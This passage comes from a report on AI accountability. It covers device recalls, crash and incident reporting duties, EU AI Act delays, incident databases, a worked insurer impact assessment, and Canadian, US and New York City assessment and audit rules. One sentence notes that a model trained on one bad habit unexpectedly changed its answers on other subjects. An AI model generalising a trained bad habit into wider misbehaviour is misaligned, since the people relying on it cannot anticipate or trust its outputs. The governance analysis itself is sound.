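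Lee and colleagues say the 43% is about double the figure for all devices that reached the market through the same route, known as 510(k). The comparison may exaggerate the difference because many of the AI devices were too new to have had a late recall, whereas the figure for all devices comes from a study of 2008 to 2017. The yearly risks above allow for the shorter follow-up and still fall over time, so recalls do seem to be concentrated early, even if the size of the difference is uncertain.

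Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and does not have to test the device prospectively on patients. The researchers used the FDA's public summaries to see which devices had any reported clinical validation. After adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Recalled devices averaged 3.4 recalls each if they had no reported validation, 1.9 if they had been tested on past data, and 2.0 if they had been tested in a prospective trial.

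The link between missing tests and recalls supports testing devices on patients' data before sale, but it doesn't prove that the missing tests caused the recalls. A manufacturer that skips validation may be less careful in other ways, and some manufacturers may have run tests that the public summaries leave out. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective evaluation, or granting clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Their averages don't show that prospective trials prevented more recalls than tests on past data, but few recalled devices had undergone either.

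Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suspect that investors push these companies to launch too early. The gap may also arise because these companies sell more units, so more users can discover a fault, and because they have larger departments to handle complaints. A device without recalls may be reliable, or it may have too few users for anyone to have noticed its mistakes. The study also could not count faults that developers fixed in ordinary software updates without declaring a recall.

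### Three reporting duties compared

| | US automated-vehicle crashes | US medical devices | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Makers and operators named by NHTSA | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals and similar facilities | Developers of high-risk systems |
| What they report | Certain crashes with the system in use up to 30 seconds before | Deaths and serious injuries; manufacturers also report dangerous malfunctions | Serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights |
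| Main deadlines | Five days for severe crashes, monthly for others | Ten working days for hospitals, 30 days for manufacturers | 15 days, or ten after a death |
| What the public sees | Monthly data with some details removed | Reports without patients' identities | No duty to publish the reports |

The first column summarises NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. A crash needs a five-day report if someone dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag inflates. A crash involving a self-driving car also needs one if a vehicle is towed away. A company must report a crash even if it has heard of it only from a news story or a lawsuit and has not verified it. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

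An earlier version of the order gave companies one day to report the worst crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that this forced them to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. The amendment also eliminated duplicate reports and reports of most minor collisions in which another vehicle hit the automated one. NHTSA estimates that annual reporting time fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208. Little safety information seems to have been lost, since companies must still file a report when a self-driving car hits something, however small the damage.

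The order covers only crashes, meaning physical contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury. Waymo does not have to report a car that illegally passes a school bus without touching anyone. NHTSA can investigate such events, but it has to learn of them some other way.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the version of the automation system, the written account of a crash, and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain. Outsiders would need these details to tell whether a car failed after leaving the conditions it was designed for, or because of a new software version. NHTSA still receives them, so the redactions limit independent researchers more than the regulator.

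The published crash counts also come without the fleet sizes or mileage needed to calculate crash rates. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies do not have to report either figure, and that a maker whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes involving driver-assistance software. One gets data from its cars automatically and learns of 95, while the other relies on customers and learns of 30. The first carmaker would appear about three times as dangerous in the public file.

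### Reporting under the EU AI Act

Unlike either US scheme, the European Union's AI Act counts breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents. A recruitment system that unlawfully rejects women could therefore cause a serious incident without physically hurting anyone. Article 72 requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems are in use, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities.

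These duties will have little effect for some time. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit assessment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

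It is less clear whether these dates formally cover Articles 72 and 73. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) ties the December 2027 date to obligations in Chapter III of the Act, but the two articles are in Chapter IX, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The practical difference is probably small, because both articles apply to high-risk systems and Chapter III contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, a developer can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

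Some high-risk systems may stay exempt even after the new dates. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Act does not apply to those already on the market unless their developers significantly modify them. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gives the example of a recruitment system that goes on sale before December 2027 and then stays outside the law indefinitely. Critics fear that companies will rush risky products to market. Soares wrote before the Omnibus was final, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the adopted law keeps this exemption and clarifies its scope.

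The exemption makes some sense because developers could not have designed older products to meet rules that did not yet apply. However, an unchanged model can still end up running outside its intended operating conditions, and the exemption would spare its developer from reporting the resulting failures.

Where the Act applies, it could also give affected people information they now lack. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets anyone complain to an authority about a suspected breach. People subject to an important decision based on certain high-risk systems can demand an explanation of the system's role. Rite Aid's customers, who allegedly did not know the shops used face recognition, had no such means of finding out. If a system breaks the rules, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most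 15 working days. The authority can also require action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

### What incident databases can show

Public databases collect AI failures from every industry, including those where no law requires reporting. Rao and colleagues list three examples: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. A hospital considering an AI scribe can search them for mistakes that other hospitals have encountered. One well-documented entry is enough to show that a particular failure can happen, which is useful when a supplier claims it can't.

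The databases are much less useful for counting incidents. Each has its own criteria for what to include, and one workshop participant complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". A driverless taxi stuck in a flood is easier to photograph than a wrongly refused loan, so if a database held 50 taxi incidents and five loan incidents, the difference could reflect journalists' interests more than the safety of either system. A rise in entries from one year to the next may mean that systems have become less safe, that more people use them, or that more reporters write about AI.

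Combining databases does not solve the problem. If two lists are independent samples of the same incidents, one can estimate the total from their overlap:

total = (incidents in A × incidents in B) / incidents in both.

If one database has 200 incidents, the other has 150, and 60 are in both, the estimated total is 500. But databases compiled from the same newspapers are not independent. Widely reported incidents will probably be in both and unreported ones in neither, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

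Some harm also can't be divided into separate incidents. If a pricing model overcharges 40,000 customers by €3 each, the total is €120,000, but no newspaper would report one customer's loss. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who ask how a database can record harm "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level". The hospital software that underrated Black patients' needs caused this kind of harm, since no patient could have detected the bias from her own treatment.

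## Impact assessment

Operators carry out impact assessments to find some harms before they happen, rather than learning of them later from incident reports. Several governments require assessments for certain systems, but there is little evidence on how many failures these assessments prevent.

### An assessment for a second insurer

Suppose a second motor insurer wants to buy the claims model. The developer built it to handle about 10,000 claims a month from private car owners in one region. The second insurer handles 20,000 claims a month, including 4,000 for delivery vans, and about 2% of its claims are fraudulent. Its investigators can check 1,600 claims a month.

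The assessment starts with the insurer's purpose, which is to use the scores to choose which claims to pay the same day and which to investigate. The insurer also writes down what it will not use the scores for, such as refusing renewals, because nobody has tested them for that. It then compares the developer's operating conditions with its own. Each difference, most obviously the vans, is a reason to look for evidence.

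Next, the insurer lists the people affected. Besides its customers, these include garage owners waiting for payment and drivers whose cars a customer has hit, who never chose this insurer. The insurer should talk to some of these people, because they may know more about the harm than its staff do. A delivery driver might explain that she earns nothing while her van is off the road, so a two-week investigation that would annoy a commuter could make her lose a contract.

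The insurer then lists possible failures and collects evidence on each from its own claims. According to the developer's figures, the model flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones. The insurer would therefore get 320 correct flags and 980 false ones a month, or 1,300 in total. It also wants to investigate 300 random unflagged claims a month to look for missed fraud, which would bring its investigators to their limit.

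A silent trial gives a different answer. For two months, investigators check a random sample of the claims that the model would have flagged. The model turns out to flag 5% of honest car claims but 15% of honest van claims, so the number of false flags a month would be

0.05 × 15,680 + 0.15 × 3,920 = 784 + 588 = 1,372.

The 320 correct flags and 300 random checks would bring the total to 1,992 claims a month, 392 more than the investigators can manage. After three months, nearly 1,200 claims would be waiting. The insurer therefore decides to use the model only for cars, where it produces 1,040 flags a month, and staff continue to sort van claims by hand.

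The insurer also sets limits for the period after launch and decides what happens if the model exceeds them.

| Possible failure | Evidence before launch | Limit after launch | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model flags too many honest claims | False flags in the silent trial, by vehicle and region | 8% of honest claims in either region | Staff sort that region's claims by hand |
| Investigators fall behind | Total flags in the silent trial | 200 claims waiting more than ten days | The insurer raises the cut-off score |
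| The model misses too much fraud | Checks of random unflagged claims | 15 frauds in six months of random checks | The insurer stops using the scores |
| Staff use the scores for something else | A list of who can see the scores | Any new use | The insurer blocks it until it has assessed it |

A limit works only if the insurer can tell when the model has crossed it. At 80% sensitivity, the model would miss 64 of the 320 frauds among car claims each month, and 1,800 random checks over six months would find about eight missed frauds. If sensitivity fell to 40%, the same checks would find about 23. With a limit of 15 missed frauds, the insurer would have about a 1% chance of stopping a model that had not changed and about a 97% chance of stopping one whose sensitivity had halved. But if sensitivity had halved, the insurer would have paid about 770 extra fraudulent claims during those six months.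 If it can't accept that loss, it needs to budget for more checks before it signs the contract.

Someone who does not gain from the savings should review the assessment, ideally with help from an outside expert. The insurer also has to name a person who can switch the model off, and keep enough trained staff to sort claims without it. The insurer should repeat the assessment when it enters a new region, accepts a new type of customer, installs a new version of the model or finds a new use for the scores. It must also review the assessment every year, because some changes, such as rising repair costs, happen without anyone making a decision.

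### What it would predict and what it would miss

This assessment would predict the unfair treatment of van drivers and the backlog, because both follow from differences the insurer already knows about. It would probably miss a shortcut such as the dishonest garage's letterhead, unless somebody examined which cues the model relied on. It could not predict that certain garages would turn dishonest two years later. The random checks might still detect the resulting fraud, because they don't require anyone to have guessed its cause.

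The real cases in earlier sections also vary in how foreseeable the failures were. If a hospital had written down what an ideal algorithm would predict, it might have noticed that medical costs were a poor proxy for illness. Baltimore County's schools could have traced who received each alert and how those people would learn of a cancellation. By contrast, AI safety experts reportedly failed to predict that training a model on one bad habit would change its answers on other subjects.

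A test can miss a failure even when people foresaw it. Anyone could have listed stopped school buses as a risk for a driverless taxi, but 100 staged encounters would probably have missed the fault in Waymo's software.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada has required federal departments to assess automated systems that make or support administrative decisions since its directive on the subject took effect in April 2019. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the measures that reduce the risk. The risk answers can add up to 169 points and the mitigation answers to 77. If R is the number of risk points and M the number of mitigation points,

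score = R if M is below 80% of 77, and 0.85R otherwise.

The score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level. A score of up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), up to 50% is Level II (moderate), up to 75% is Level III (high), and a higher score is Level IV (very high). A project with 92 risk points has a score of 54%, which is Level III. If it also has at least 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 46%, which is Level II.

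A project with a high impact level can still go ahead, but it faces stricter duties, such as more human involvement in decisions. Projects at Levels II to IV need a peer review, with at least one expert at Levels II and III, according to a Government of Canada guide (2025). Departments must complete the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system is used, and publish the final version. The government acknowledges that risks are hard to anticipate during development, so departments must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

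### Rules elsewhere

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires certain operators to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It would not cover the hypothetical motor insurer. The operator must describe how it will use the system, who may be affected, what harm they may suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if the harm occurs. It must then send the results to the national authority.

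The Digital Omnibus postponed this duty to 2 December 2027. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, notes in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the assessment survived pressure to weaken or remove it. But the amended law lets operators refer to their data protection assessments, and EDRi worries that some will look only at data protection. An operator could show that it stores claims securely, for example, without finding out whether van drivers wait longer for their money. In November 2025 the European Commission said it was preparing a template.

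The US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, in April 2025. It gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to either stop "high-impact" uses of AI or introduce minimum safeguards for them, including an impact assessment, tests before launch, monitoring and a way to appeal. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* explains that small, short pilots can be exempt, and that an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or obstruct critical work. Agencies must disclose waivers publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

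ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is a voluntary international standard for AI impact assessments. It offers any organisation guidance on when to do an assessment, whom to involve and what to document.

| | Canada | EU, Article 27 | US, M-25-21 | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Federal departments | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Federal agencies | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it |
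| What the public sees | The completed questionnaire | Article 27 has no duty to publish the assessment | A list of AI uses, and any waivers | Whatever the organisation chooses to publish |
| What follows from a bad result | Stricter duties at higher levels | No pass mark, but the authority sees the result | The agency must fix the problem, get a waiver or stop | The organisation decides |
| Start | April 2019 | 2 December 2027 | April 2025, with safeguards due by 3 April 2026 | Published in May 2025 |

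Colorado was going to require assessments from private companies too. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that played a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that on 14 May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law does not require impact assessments, according to a comparison in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* by another firm, Shook, Hardy & Bacon. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that legislators removed important safety and testing requirements.

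### Organisations that assess themselves

In all these schemes, the organisation that wants to use a system also assesses it. The organisation has the best access to the facts, but also a reason to find little risk.

Canada's instructions make this problem worse. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but on risk questions it means that a department can get a lower risk score by knowing less about its system. If the department responsible for the project with 92 risk points could not answer questions worth ten of those points, the project's score would fall from 54% to 49%, and it would move from Level III to Level II without any change to the system.

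Peer review partly addresses this criticism, since an outside expert can challenge a doubtful response. But a department that rates its own project Level I does not need a peer review, so the projects whose risks it has underestimated most may go without one.

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises the questions in a completed Canadian impact assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. The assessment contained little about why the tool might have undesirable effects. Officials had to answer yes or no to questions such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?", with no room to explain. Fixed answers make it easier to compare projects and calculate a score, but they are less useful to a reader who wants to know how a particular system could fail.

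US agencies also decide for themselves which uses are high-impact. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Energy moved two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant out of the high-impact category, which exempted them from the safeguards. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These decisions may be correct, since an office assistant does not obviously put anyone's rights or safety at risk. But the agencies made them as the M-25-21 deadline approached, and Energy did not respond to FedScoop's questions.

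Other agencies did withdraw systems. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all the required fields for its 90 active high-impact uses and retired four others or returned them to an earlier stage. This is some of the best evidence that requiring assessments can change what operators do, if the requirement comes with a deadline and a consequence. The evidence is still weak, because agencies retire software for many reasons and the inventories do not show whether the remaining 90 uses work well.

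Five departments had posted no update and did not respond to FedScoop. One was Homeland Security, whose agents photograph people and identify them with a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify. The department was in a partial government shutdown at the time, but agencies had known of the deadline for a year and had been working on similar rules since March 2024.

### Assessments that come too late

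Many of the US systems were already in use when the duty to assess them began. Once an agency has paid for software and its staff rely on it, a bad result is harder to act on. The second insurer could restrict its purchase to car claims because it ran the trial before it signed. If it had run the trial a year later, it might already have dismissed the staff who sorted van claims by hand.

Canada requires departments to start the assessment at the design phase, which addresses this criticism on paper. The rule's effect is harder to check, because departments publish the final version, which does not show whether the first version influenced the design. Publication also seems incomplete. The law professor Teresa Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal, "and some are".

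In November 2025 Canada also published a register of AI systems across the federal government. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) studied all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. About a quarter did not specify what data the system used, and entries rarely explained how staff learn to interpret its output or recognise its mistakes. Departments may not have to assess many of these systems, because 86% are for internal use and so may play no part in decisions about the public. But without a link from each entry to its assessment, an outsider can't tell whether a missing assessment was unnecessary, unfinished or unpublished.

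### New York City's audit law

New York City tried to solve the problem of self-assessment by requiring an independent auditor. Since July 2023, under Local Law 144, employers may not use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote unless an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

The audit is narrower than an impact assessment. Its main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. US employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But a tool that selected people at random would have a ratio close to 1, so a good ratio doesn't show that the tool chooses suitable candidates. *From Transparency to Accountability and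 Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The law does not require employers to act on a bad audit result, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. The same paper cites a count of only 19 published audits in the first six months.

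For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators tested compliance by searching the websites of 391 employers for the documents a job applicant should be able to find. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). An employer without a published audit may have broken the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool is exempt, so these figures are not compliance rates. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

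The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, later examined how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. His auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city's department had found one, according to Risk Template's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The potential violations were not proven, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate, but the difference suggests that the city was missing cases. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

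The Comptroller's newsletter, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains that the city had trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI. Applicants often did not know about it either, so, like Rite Aid's customers, they could hardly complain. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to improve enforcement.

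The city government has a similar problem with its own software. A separate state audit criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. The increase could mean agencies are reporting more fully, or just using more tools.

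### What visa applicants can find out

Even a published assessment may be of little use to the people affected. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared Canada's assessment of its software for sorting visitor-visa applications with 3,227 posts from five Reddit immigration forums. Only about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160, were in topics about these visas.

The software sorts applications by complexity and can approve the eligibility part of simple ones. Only officers can refuse an application, and they make every final decision. They do not see the software's rules or its analysis of the case, which should reduce automation bias. The immigration department put the system at Level II and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

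Only nine of the questionnaire's 65 risk questions call for a long answer, and the published version contains little about which facts determine how the software sorts an application. The department says it has documented its tests for bias, but many of the documents it mentions are not public. A peer reviewer from the National Research Council praised the model, a decision tree, for its transparency but suggested trying more complex methods. The department kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain. The model was therefore transparent to officials and the reviewer but not to applicants.

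On Reddit, applicants tried to work out the criteria by comparing their bank balances, family ties and travel histories. One wrote that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. Another wanted her parents with her when she gave birth, and feared that a second refusal would hurt their chances later. Das and colleagues argue that the assessment does not adequately capture the harm of waiting and uncertainty.

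The posts do not show that the software caused any of this, since officers decide which applications to refuse and people with problems are more likely to post. Sorting could make complex applications wait longer if officers deal with the simple ones first. It could also shorten everyone's wait by saving officers time. The department could find out by comparing waiting times for simple and complex applications before and after it introduced the software. It could then set a maximum wait for each group in the next assessment and publish the results, so that applicants have a better idea of how long they will wait.
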